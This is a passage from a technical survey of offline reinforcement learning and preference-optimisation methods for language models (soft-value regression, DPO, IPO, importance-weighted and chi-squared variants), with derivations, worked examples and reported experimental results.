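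Many logs don't contain groups of responses to the same prompt. For these, Richemond and colleagues tried taking the variance over a batch of different prompts. This avoids the second network but treats differences between prompts as if they were differences between responses. The resulting policy beat the starting model and didn't collapse, but it did worse than DRO-V.

The Kimi team's *policy mirror descent* (2025) uses the same regression in repeated rounds. In each round the current policy writes a group of responses and also becomes the new reference policy. As *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* reconstructs the method, its authors start from the squared loss with the exact soft value, then approximate that value by the mean reward of the group, $\bar r$. The final update weights each response by

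$$r(x,y)-\bar r-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y|x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the group.

The approximation is accurate only when $\beta$ is large. In the example the mean reward is 0.9, while the soft value is 0.92 at $\beta=10$, 1.14 at $\beta=1$ and 1.84 at $\beta=0.1$. The mean is never above the soft value, so the error always makes the step smaller. At $\beta=1$, one fully solved round raises the probability of C from 0.2 to 0.417 instead of 0.471.

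Small steps still add up because each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference. If each round reached its exact optimum, $k$ rounds with coefficient $\beta$ would give the same policy as one round with $\beta/k$. Ten rounds at $\beta=10$ would therefore match the optimum for $\beta=1$, and further rounds would move the policy closer to always writing C. A fixed log supports only the first round as designed, because later rounds need responses from the updated policy.

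### Estimating the soft value in advance

The soft value $V^*$ depends only on the rewards and the reference policy, so one can estimate it once, before training. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (Brantley, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this in a method called A*-PO. For each training question, the reference model writes eight solutions and a program checks them. The estimate of $V^*$ is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the average $e^{r/\beta}$ over the eight solutions.

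Only this first stage is offline. In the second stage, the current policy generates one new solution per question and is trained on it with the squared loss. Because the value is already known, the method needs neither a value network nor a group of fresh responses.

Brantley and colleagues use two different coefficients, $\beta_1=0.5$ for the value estimate and $\beta_2=0.001$ for the loss. With rewards of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a question that the reference model solves once in eight attempts gets an estimated value of 0.29. The identity requires the exact soft value for $\beta_2$, which is 0.998, so no policy can bring the loss to zero. This mismatch is mostly harmless with fresh samples, because a baseline doesn't change the average gradient in online training.

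Training on a fixed log would be more likely to collapse. Suppose the reference model wrote the log and one logged solution in eight is right. The mean reward is then 0.125, so a baseline of 0.29 is above the level at which unweighted training starts to collapse. The KL term would cancel the penalty on a wrong solution only after the solution's log-probability had fallen by 290, so in practice it would give no protection. Offline training with precomputed values should use the same, larger $\beta$ in both places.

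The results are good for the cost. All methods below started from Qwen2.5-7B and trained on the MATH problems.

| Method | MATH500 accuracy | Training hours | KL from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 62.8% | – | – |
| PPO | 74.4% | 20.5 | 0.133 |
| GRPO | 73.2% | 20.2 | 0.172 |
| A*-PO | 76.2% | 11.0 | 0.078 |

The hours for A*-PO include the first stage. GRPO had only two responses per question here, which makes its baseline noisy, so the comparison probably understates how well GRPO can perform. At 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the three methods were about equally accurate.

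With the 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose with the number of reference samples and levelled off at eight. The method is still weak on questions that the reference model rarely solves. At a success rate of 5%, all eight attempts fail two times in three, and the estimated value is then 0. Brantley and colleagues therefore assume a minimum success rate on every question in their guarantee. In a separate test, they dropped questions on which all eight attempts failed, which cut training time by 28% without hurting accuracy.

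The first stage also requires a reward for newly written responses, which a log of user clicks can't supply.

### Two routes to a correct off-policy gradient

These methods leave out importance weights and rely on the KL term. Cao and colleagues prove that the choice between the two is close to forced. They consider updates of the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\omega(y)\left(R_\pi(y)-b(x)\right)\nabla\log\pi(y|x)\right]$$

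where $\omega$ is any weight on whole responses, $b$ is any baseline that depends only on the prompt, and $R_\pi$ is the reward, with or without the KL term $-\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. They call an update *consistent* if it leaves the optimal policy where it is.

For a softmax policy, the update is zero at $\pi^*$ only if the product $\mu(y)\,\omega(y)\,(R_{\pi^*}(y)-b(x))$ is proportional to $\pi^*(y|x)$. There are two cases:

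- Without a KL term, $\pi^*$ writes only responses with the highest reward. The weight then has to be proportional to $\pi^*/\mu$, the whole-response importance weight, for every response whose reward differs from the baseline.
- With a KL term, $R_{\pi^*}(y)$ equals the soft value for every response, so $R_{\pi^*}(y)-b(x)$ is a constant. If the constant isn't zero, the weight again has to be $\pi^*/\mu$. If the baseline equals the soft value, the constant is zero and any weight will do.

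In the first route, the variance of long products explodes. The second requires a KL penalty and the right baseline. In the example, suppose training has reached the optimum but uses a baseline of 0.9. Every response, good or bad, then has a residual of 0.243, so the update amounts to imitating the logged responses. If the reference policy generated them, this pulls the probability of C back from 0.471 towards 0.2.

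The group mean satisfies the condition as long as it includes the log-ratios, because at the optimum it is then the average of identical numbers. The mean of the raw rewards, which policy mirror descent uses, is only an approximation.

The theorem explains why, when all tokens of a response share a weight, KL-free training on old data has no exact correction that takes little compute. It does not apply directly to PPO, GRPO or CISPO, which weight each token separately.

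"Consistent" is also a weak word here. It means that training would stay at the optimal policy if it got there. It doesn't mean that training will get there, or that no other policy would be equally stable. For the variance loss, Cao and colleagues give a separate guarantee. With probability at least $1-\zeta$, the policy $\hat\pi$ that minimises the loss on $n$ prompts falls short of the best regularised score by at most a constant times

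$$(H+B)\sqrt{\frac{(1+C)\,\log(|\Pi|/\zeta)}{n}}$$

Here $H$ is the number of tokens, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies, and $B$ limits the size of $\beta$ times the log-ratio of a whole response. $C$ measures how badly the logged data covers the worst-covered candidate policy, so the guarantee requires coverage of every candidate, including bad ones.

Cao and colleagues showed this failure in a small test. A policy makes six left-or-right choices, each worth +1 or −1, and the log has 128 groups of eight attempts. The variance loss gave a policy 0.012 below the optimum when the behaviour policy chose wrongly 30% of the time, but 1.33 below when it chose wrongly 1% of the time, because the log then contained too little evidence about wrong choices.

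More data hardly helped. With wrong choices at one in a thousand and $\beta=0.4$, the shortfall stayed near 1.5 with up to a million groups, out of a best possible score of about 4.35. The loss was below $10^{-13}$ in the inspected runs, so training had minimised it almost completely. As in the example with B missing, the policy had moved probability to choices that the log didn't contain. In a similar setting, copying the log left a shortfall of only 0.06. The same paper proves that with a lowered baseline, the log only needs to cover a single good policy (see the section on penalties).

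The other assumption is that transitions are deterministic, meaning that the policy's choices fully determine the next state. This holds for a single response but fails in conversations and in tasks with unpredictable tool outputs. If a user happens to reply helpfully, the conversation's reward is higher than its soft value predicts, and every later token has a positive residual that it did not cause. The optimal policy is then generally not a stationary point of the update.

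### Giving each token its share

The regression described so far constrains only the sum of a response's token log-ratios. Two methods for multi-step reasoning, DQO (direct Q-function optimisation; Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2024) and OREO (Wang, Hao and colleagues), apply the identity at each step instead. At the optimum, $\beta$ times a token's log-ratio equals the token's reward plus the resulting change in soft value.

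In the example, the prompt has a soft value of 1.143, and the prefix that A and B share has a soft value of 0.729. The target log-ratio for the shared first token is therefore −0.414. The second token of A raises the value from 0.729 to 1, so its target is +0.271. The two targets add up to −0.143, the target for A as a whole. Response-level regression uses only this total, which shows that A's value is slightly below the prompt's. Token-level regression uses a separate target for each token, so it distinguishes A's poor first token from its good second one.

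If the log covered every response, both versions would lead to the same policy, since B also begins with the shared token and its residual would supply the missing information. The token-level version helps when the log is sparse and the value network can generalise from similar prefixes, but that network has to estimate the value of unfinished reasoning. Brantley and colleagues say they avoid using a value network because of the extra resources it needs.

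A one-token target is also slow to learn from. The reward for a mathematical solution comes at the last token, so the values of early prefixes depend on a long chain of estimates, each of which can become accurate only after the next one does. Cao and colleagues note that the identity holds over stretches of any length, because the intermediate values cancel. Since the value of the final state is zero, the value of a prefix at the optimum equals the sum of all later rewards minus $\beta$ times the sum of all later log-ratios.

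DQO uses this through *λ-returns*, which average over stretches of different lengths. Each extra token multiplies a stretch's weight by $\lambda$, so $\lambda=0$ uses only the next token and $\lambda=1$ uses the rest of the response. Long solutions need $\lambda$ close to 1, because the final reward of a 1,000-token solution reaches the first token with a weight of about 0.37 at $\lambda=0.999$ but almost zero at $\lambda=0.95$.

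Longer stretches bring back the off-policy problem. Before the policy reaches the optimum, the return along a logged continuation depends on how the behaviour policy finished the response, which may differ from how the current policy would finish it. DQO corrects the value estimates with importance sampling, but this adds some of the variance that the regression was supposed to avoid and requires the behaviour policy's probabilities.

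In conversations, short stretches have an advantage over longer ones, whose returns include the randomness of one particular conversation. If the next prefix includes a random user reply and a frozen copy of the network supplies that prefix's value, the squared loss averages over possible replies, much as implicit Q-learning does.

### Beta, length and extreme log-ratios

$\beta$ sets both how greedy the policy becomes and how strongly the squared loss controls it. At $\beta=1$, a residual of 0.1 corresponds to an error of 0.1 in the log-ratio, which changes a probability by about 10%. At $\beta=0.001$, the same residual allows a log-ratio error of 100. A smaller $\beta$ also weakens the restoring force. The penalty on B vanishes at a probability of 0.096 when $\beta=1$, but only at about $3\times10^{-9}$ when $\beta=0.1$.

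A large $\beta$ is a problem for long responses, because the log-ratio is a sum over tokens while the reward is a single number. In the normal model from the section on importance weights, the log-ratio of a 1,000-token response has a standard deviation of 3.2. With $\beta=1$ and rewards scaled to a standard deviation of 1, as in DRO, most of the squared loss comes from the log-ratios, and training mainly pulls the policy back to the reference. A $\beta$ that suits short answers is probably too large for long chains of reasoning.

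The target also limits how much the policy can learn from responses the reference model did not write. Training aims to multiply the reference probability of a response by $e^{(r-V)/\beta}$. For an excellent human answer whose reward is 2 above the soft value, this factor is only 7.4 at $\beta=1$, so an answer the reference model would almost never write remains very unlikely after training. Reward-weighted imitation of the same log would raise its probability much further. Regression therefore works better on logs whose responses the reference model could plausibly have produced.

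Log-ratios have no lower limit, and a squared loss gives the largest residuals the most influence. If an update happens to lower the log-probability of one logged response by 50, its residual at $\beta=1$ is about 50, and that response can dominate the gradient of its batch. The next update would correctly raise the probability again, but such a large update can also distort the probabilities of other responses. Cao and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming the bound $B$. The optimal policy always satisfies a bound of this kind, because its log-ratios are differences between rewards and soft values, divided by $\beta$, but a network in the middle of training may not.

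## Learning directly from preference pairs

Regression on the regularised optimum needs a reward for every response and an estimate of the soft value for every prompt. Preference pairs provide neither, but a method can learn from them without either. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is based on subtracting the identity for one response from the identity for another response to the same prompt, which cancels the soft value they share.

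### From the identity to a classification loss

Let $y_w$ be the response that the rater preferred and $y_l$ the other one. Define the *margin* of a policy on this pair as

$$h=\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}$$

At the optimum, reward minus $\beta$ times the log-ratio equals $V^*(x)$ for both responses, so $r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)=\beta h$. In the three-response example with $\beta=1$, the optimal log-ratios of A and B are −0.143 and −1.143. Their difference is 1, the same as the difference in reward.

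Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rater then prefers $y_w$ with probability $\sigma(\beta h)$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, fit the policy by maximising the likelihood of the logged labels:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma(\beta h)\right]$$

This is the usual loss for training a reward model, with $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in place of the reward. The policy therefore serves as its own reward model, and training needs no value network, normaliser or new samples.

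Each update raises the log-probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, both with weight $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$. The factor $\sigma(-\beta h)$ starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.12 at $\beta h = 2$ and 0.007 at $\beta h = 5$. The penalty on a bad response therefore fades once the pair is well separated, unlike the penalty in unweighted REINFORCE. The model degenerated when trained without this factor.

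In the first experiments, GPT-4 rated the DPO model's summaries of Reddit posts above human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. On news articles, which neither model was trained on, the rates were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO. The models had at most 6 billion parameters, and the researchers had barely tuned $\beta$.

### In what sense this is offline reinforcement learning

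DPO solves an offline reinforcement learning problem, although the algorithm is ordinary classification and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues present it as a way to avoid reinforcement learning. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) treats this problem as an offline contextual bandit and shows that, if the Bradley-Terry model holds, DPO with unlimited data has the same optimal policy as the KL-penalised objective.

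However, DPO has no pessimism, and its derivation assumes that the log covers everything the reference policy can write. The original method samples both responses in each pair from the reference policy. If another model wrote the responses, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues first fine-tune a reference policy on the preferred ones to bring it closer to that model.

### Responses that nobody compared

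Suppose that raters compared only A and B, so C is absent from the log. They prefer A 73% of the time, as its one-point lead in reward implies. At $\beta=1$, DPO reaches its minimum whenever A is 4.53 times as likely as B. Every row of this table satisfies that condition and has the same loss:

| C (not in the log) | A | B | Expected reward if C is worth 2 | Expected reward if C is worth −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
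| 0 | 0.819 | 0.181 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 0.200 | 0.655 | 0.145 | 1.06 | 0.26 |
| 0.471 | 0.433 | 0.096 | 1.38 | −0.51 |
| 0.900 | 0.082 | 0.018 | 1.88 | −1.72 |

In the last two rows, the preferred response A is less likely than under the reference policy, which gave it 0.5. This drop can be correct. When C is worth 2, the third row is the true optimum, because A should lose probability to a better response. But DPO has no information about C, so the loss would be the same if C were harmful.

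Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested this in a small artificial environment with a log of one preference pair (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, 2024). They trained a small recurrent network separately with DPO, IPO (described below) and SLiC, a similar method that uses a hinge loss. All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the log, while the probability of the logged sequences fell.

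### Why the preferred response loses probability

A can become less likely under this loss, but it doesn't have to. If each response has its own logit, DPO raises A's logit, lowers B's by the same amount and leaves C's unchanged. Training that starts from the reference policy then ends with probabilities of 0.68 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.17 for C. A's probability rises throughout, so when preferred responses become less likely in language models, the cause must be shared parameters.

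*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) explains how this happens. A language model computes the logit of a token $z$ as the inner product of a hidden embedding $\mathbf h$ of the text so far and the token's unembedding $\mathbf W_z$. Training on one pair of single-token responses moves $\mathbf h$ in the direction $\mathbf W_{y_w}-\mathbf W_{y_l}$. This raises the logit of every other token whose unembedding points the same way.

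Suppose the vectors have only one coordinate, which measures agreement and is +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −1.5 for "Never". Training to prefer "No" to "Never" increases the hidden coordinate. If it increases by 1, the logits change by +1, −1 and −1.5. "No" gains 0.5 on "Never", so the loss falls, but "Yes" gains 2 on "No".

This also happens in real models. Razin and colleagues trained three models with DPO on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The table shows the largest drop during training, averaged over ten prompts.

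| Model | Preferred / rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | variants of "No" and "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No / Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | variants of "No" and "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | variants of "Sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "Yes" |

The largest drop in probability was harmless because the probability moved to other spellings of the same answer. The damage occurred when the two responses in a pair had similar meanings.

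Safety training produces many such pairs. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses per unsafe prompt from models that already refused most of the time, and labelled refusals as preferred. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Each model had generated its own training responses, so the drop was not caused by training on text from another source.

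Razin and colleagues measure how similar the two responses in a pair are by summing the hidden embeddings over each response, taking the inner product of the two sums, and subtracting the squared length of the preferred response's sum. When they trained on groups of 512 pairs, preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in groups with low scores. Keeping only the 5% of safety pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates above their starting level. This worked better than adding a likelihood term to the loss, but it discards nearly all the data. Keeping much more than 15% brought the problem back.

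A fall in the likelihood of preferred responses is not a reliable sign of failure. The reference policy has usually been fine-tuned on these responses, so their average log-ratio is roughly $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$, which must become negative as the policy moves away from the reference. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that win rates first rose as these likelihoods fell, and declined only after further drift.

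### When every label agrees

If raters prefer A to B every time, no finite difference in reward fits the labels. The DPO loss then has no minimum, because a larger difference always lowers it. Azar and colleagues show that the optimal policy gives B zero probability whatever the value of $\beta$.

Changing $\beta$ only changes how far the policy has moved when the loss reaches a given value. To bring the loss on one pair down to 0.01, $\beta h$ has to reach 4.6, so the margin $h$ has to reach 4.6 at $\beta=1$, 46 at $\beta=0.1$ and 460 at $\beta=0.01$. Lowering $\beta$ therefore allows much more drift, and raising it only delays the drift.

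Most preference logs contain one label per pair, so nearly every pair looks noiseless. Even when three raters label a pair and the true preference is 80%, all three agree 52% of the time.

Azar and colleagues argue that training a separate reward model protects against this. In practice, such models are regularised and underfit the labels, so their rewards stay finite and the KL penalty can still balance them. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

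### Over-optimisation within one pass

*Over-optimisation* means that quality falls as the policy moves farther from the reference. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human ones. For each loss, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. At 6.9 billion parameters, runs with a weak constraint did best after 25% of the first pass through the data, so repeated passes did not cause the decline.

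The win rates followed the curve $d\,(a-b\log d)$, where $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})}$, which earlier researchers had fitted to online training with a reward model. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately. Within a given model size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy at classifying pairs was clearly related to the win rate, so developers cannot rely on either to decide when to stop training.

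Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, offer an explanation based on the shape of the loss. Near the reference policy,

$$-\log\sigma(\beta h)\approx\log 2-\frac{\beta h}{2}+\frac{\beta^2h^2}{8}$$

The linear term increases the margin, and the squared term limits it. If the pairs come from the current policy, the gradient of the average squared margin is proportional to that of the KL penalty. On a fixed log, the squared term limits only the ratios between logged responses. It approximates the KL penalty well at the start of training and less well as the policy drifts.

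### Bounded margins and smoothed labels

The simplest changes to the loss give the margin a finite target. Azar and colleagues' *identity preference optimisation* (IPO) replaces the reward in the KL-penalised objective with the probability that a rater prefers the response over one from the behaviour policy. This probability never exceeds 1, so even unanimous labels cannot overwhelm the KL penalty.

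The optimal margin is then the difference between two such probabilities divided by $\beta$, which IPO fits by least squares. Each pair enters in both orders, once with target $1/\beta$ and once with target 0. Adding the two squared errors gives, up to constants,

$$L_{\text{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

*Label smoothing* keeps the DPO loss but assumes that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels are wrong. *Conservative DPO*, which *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) credits to Mitchell, adds the ordinary loss, weighted by $1-\varepsilon$, to the loss for the reversed label, weighted by $\varepsilon$. *Robust DPO* subtracts the reversed-label term instead and divides the result by $1-2\varepsilon$ (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). Its average over randomly flipped labels equals the loss on clean labels. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic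 Target Margins* (2025) calls the conservative formula robust DPO.

The table gives the margin between A and B at which each loss is smallest.

| Loss | Raters prefer A 73% of the time | Raters always prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $1/\beta$ | no limit |
| IPO | $0.23/\beta$ | $0.5/\beta$ |
| Conservative DPO, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | $0.78/\beta$ | $2.2/\beta$ |
| Robust DPO, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | $1.32/\beta$ | no limit |

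IPO and conservative DPO keep the margin from growing without limit, although a small $\beta$ still allows a large one. At $\beta=0.01$, IPO's target for a unanimous pair is 50. Robust DPO makes the runaway growth worse. Its gradient with respect to $\beta h$ never falls below $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ in size, or 0.125 in the example, so training keeps pushing a logged pair apart however well separated it already is. Robust DPO corrects the bias from wrong labels but needs another safeguard against drift.

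When each pair has one label, IPO's fixed target is the same for a pair of nearly equal responses as for a pair with an obvious winner, as *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out. IPO therefore separates the first pair too much and the second too little. If several raters have judged each pair, a method can use the share of votes instead. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) shrinks the update towards zero as the vote approaches an even split.

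A bounded margin can also leave the policy favouring the rejected response. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that this happens even at zero IPO loss if the reference policy favours the rejected response by a factor of more than $e^{1/(2\beta)}$, or 1.65 at $\beta=1$. This results from staying close to the reference, so it is not unique to IPO. At $\beta=2$, the optimal policy in the three-response example still produces A more often than the better response C.

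In Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues' experiments, IPO reached lower KL divergences than DPO at the same $\beta$, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model showed little or no over-optimisation. But IPO doesn't help with responses outside the log. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO limits the ratio within each pair without keeping the policy close to the reference. A policy that produces the unlogged response C 99% of the time can still have an IPO loss of zero. Razin and colleagues found that likelihoods fell similarly with IPO and DPO. Conservative DPO has the same problem, because its loss also depends only on the margin.

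### Correcting for length

DPO sums log-ratios over tokens, so the same per-token change has a larger effect in a longer response. If training raises each token's log-probability by 0.01, the log-ratio rises by 5 for a 500-token response but by only 0.5 for a 50-token one. When raters tend to prefer longer answers, the policy can fit many labels by favouring length. This may partly explain why DPO's answers were so long in Baheti and colleagues' comparison.

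*Length normalisation* divides each response's log-probability by its number of tokens. With this change, both responses in the example gain 0.01. SimPO, which Meng and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses length normalisation, drops the reference policy and adds a target margin. Its loss no longer follows from the KL-penalised objective, because that objective's identity holds for the log-ratio of the whole response. Without a reference policy, the loss also has no term that measures drift. It still compares only two logged responses, so it doesn't determine what happens to other responses.

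*Length regularisation* instead adds a term to the DPO margin that corrects for the difference in length between the two responses. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tried it on the 2.8-billion-parameter model. It improved length-adjusted win rates but did not eliminate over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. Length is only one of the features the policy can exploit, though weaker models relied on it more.

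### Reweighting the pairs by importance

Nguyen and colleagues address the drift itself. They multiply each pair's loss by an importance weight, so that the log stands in for pairs from the current policy:

$$w=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}$$

If the reference policy generated the pairs and both it and the current policy can produce the same responses, the weighted loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss on pairs sampled from the current policy. The squared term then again has the same gradient as the KL penalty. The weight should be held constant when computing the gradient, because otherwise the policy could lower the loss by making both responses unlikely.

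A product of two whole-response ratios varies even more than a single ratio, so Nguyen and colleagues cap the product $w$ at a constant $c$. Their text describes an upper limit, $\min(w,c)$, but their printed formula takes the maximum, which would set a lower limit. In their tests, a moderate cap with $\log c=1$ worked best, with a win rate of about 92%.

In practice, the weight mainly slows training as the policy drifts. In the table without C, the weight is 0.28 at the true optimum for the pair of A and B. When C has 90% of the probability, the weight is 0.01 and training on the pair has almost stopped. Nguyen and colleagues observed that average ratios fell during training and compare the effect to early stopping. The lower weight prevents further drift but doesn't reverse the drift that has already happened.

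The IS-DPO method was tested by training Llama-3.2-3B for two passes over the data to summarise Reddit posts. A larger reward model supplied the preference labels and judged the results.

- At $\beta=0.01$, DPO and most of its modified versions peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined. IS-DPO kept improving or stayed level. Its $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ stopped at about 5.5, a divergence of roughly 30 nats and far below that of the others. Only a chi-squared penalty also avoided over-optimisation.
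- At $\beta=0.1$, IS-DPO moved farther from the reference than the other methods and achieved a higher win rate.

Across the three values of $\beta$ tested (0.01, 0.05 and 0.1), IS-DPO had the highest average win rates. The gains on dialogue and general instructions, at $\beta=0.05$, were smaller:

| Method | Helpful and Harmless, GPT-4 win rate | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
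| DPO | 71.1% | 5.81% | 5.39 |
| DPO with length regularisation | 58.0% | 3.71% | 5.24 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 67.2% | 6.85% | 5.09 |
| IS-DPO | 74.0% | 6.33% | 5.44 |

The method seems most useful when $\beta$ is small and nobody can monitor quality during training. It is least suited to long responses, because most of their weights would be at the cap or close to zero, and to responses from unknown sources, because the reference policy's probabilities are the wrong denominator for their weights.

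## Penalties that make the model distrust unseen responses

Pessimistic methods lower the estimated reward of responses missing from the log, which gives them a stronger theoretical guarantee than IS-DPO. The importance weight in IS-DPO slows training once the policy has drifted, but it doesn't lower those estimates.

### Covering one good policy instead of all of them

Suppose a method estimates the expected reward of every candidate policy and picks the policy with the highest estimate, $\hat\pi$. This policy can be worse than some good policy $\pi$ because the method underestimates $\pi$ or overestimates $\hat\pi$. Since $\hat\pi$ could be any candidate, ruling out overestimation requires a log that covers all of them, which theorists call *all-policy coverage*.

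A pessimistic method instead compares lower bounds. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true expected reward of a policy and $\hat J(\pi)$ a lower bound on it. If $\hat\pi$ has the highest lower bound, then for any other policy $\pi$

$$J(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\hat J(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\hat J(\pi)\;=\;J(\pi)-\left[J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)\right]$$

The shortfall is at most the term in square brackets, which is small whenever the log covers $\pi$ well, however badly it covers the other candidates. This weaker requirement is called *single-policy coverage*. The bound also protects against learning a policy much worse than the one that produced the log, because the log covers that policy.

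In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang and colleagues measure coverage with the coefficient

$$C^\pi=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

assuming that the reference policy generated the log. In the three-response example, $C^\pi$ is 1 for the reference policy, 1.5 for the optimal policy at $\beta=1$ and 5 for a policy that always writes C. Under a single-policy guarantee, the number of preference pairs needed grows in proportion to the coefficient of the policy one hopes to match. Under an all-policy guarantee, it grows with the largest coefficient of any candidate. If one candidate always writes a particular 100-token response whose tokens each have a reference probability of 0.5, that coefficient is $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$.

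The single-policy coverage coefficient $C^\pi$ can also be large. It equals one plus the variance of the whole-response importance weight, so under the normal model of token ratios it is 2.7 for responses of 100 tokens and 22,000 for responses of 1,000 tokens.

### Why the KL penalty is too weak

In this example, a policy always writes one particular response to a prompt. The log holds 10,000 responses to the same prompt, drawn from the reference policy, and each rating has random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

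| Reference probability of the response | Expected copies in the log | Typical error of its average rating | KL divergence | $C^\pi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 0.1 | 4.6 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 9.2 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 13.8 | 1,000,000 |

The log almost certainly contains no copy of the response in the last row, so the error of 10 means that the data provide no useful estimate. The error grows a hundredfold from the first row to the last, while the KL divergence only triples. A KL penalty strong enough for the rare responses would restrict the policy far too much on the common ones.

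The error grows as the square root of $C^\pi$, so a penalty proportional to $C^\pi$ grows at least as fast. Huang and colleagues prove more generally that a fitted reward model's average error on a new policy's responses is at most proportional to $\sqrt{C^\pi}$ times its error on the reference policy's responses.

### Pessimistic reward models

Pessimism can be built into the reward model. In 2023, theorists proposed keeping every reward function that fits the labels well enough and judging each policy by the one least favourable to it. This works when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. *Self-Play with Adversarial Critic* (Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) points out that it is unclear how to construct this set of reward functions when the reward model is a neural network.

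A practical substitute is to train several reward models on the same log and use the lowest score for each response. If three models score the unlogged response B at 4, 1 and −1, training uses −1. Coste and colleagues reported in 2023 that ensembles of reward models reduce over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues reported the same that year, but found that ensembles do not eliminate it. Models trained on the same log can all overrate the same response, in which case even the lowest score is too high.

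The four methods below avoid constructing a set of plausible reward functions, much as conservative Q-learning avoids one for token values.

### The chi-squared penalty

Huang and colleagues add a second divergence to the KL penalty. With $z=\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$, the *chi-squared divergence* is half the average of $(z-1)^2$ over the reference policy's responses, which equals $(C^\pi-1)/2$. Their method, χPO, follows the derivation of DPO:

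1. At the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, $r-\beta\log z$ is the same for every response. For a penalty that averages some other function $f(z)$ over the reference policy's responses, the constant quantity is $r-\beta f'(z)$.
2. The chi-squared divergence alone doesn't work, because its optimal policy can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, where the identity fails. Adding the KL divergence keeps every probability positive.
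3. The sum of the two has $f'(z)=z+\log z$. Huang and colleagues call this the *link function*, $\phi(z)$.
4. Subtracting the identity for one response from the identity for the other cancels the constant, as in DPO.

The resulting loss is

$$L_{\chi\text{PO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\mathrm{clip}\left(\beta\phi(z_w)-\beta\phi(z_l),\,-2R,\,2R\right)\right)\right]$$

where $z_w$ and $z_l$ are the ratios of the preferred and rejected responses and $R$ is the largest possible reward. DPO has $\log z$ in place of $\phi(z)$ and no clip. For a response that has become 20 times as likely, $\log z$ is 3 and $\phi(z)$ is 23, so a given reward now justifies a much smaller increase in probability. Under the optimal policy, the ratio can't exceed roughly $1+R/\beta$, compared with $e^{R/\beta}$ for the KL penalty alone. For ratios well below 1, the two link functions nearly coincide.

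Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses and a log of 100 pairs. The reference policy writes a safe response half the time, two rare responses 0.5% of the time each, and a worthless response the rest of the time. The safe response is worth 0.5, one rare response is worth 1, and the other is worth 0. There is a 13% chance that neither rare response appears in the log, in which case the labels can't show which one is good. Suppose this happens and the fitted reward model swaps their values.

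| $\beta$ | KL: probability of the bad rare response | KL: true expected reward | χPO: probability of the bad rare response | χPO: true expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
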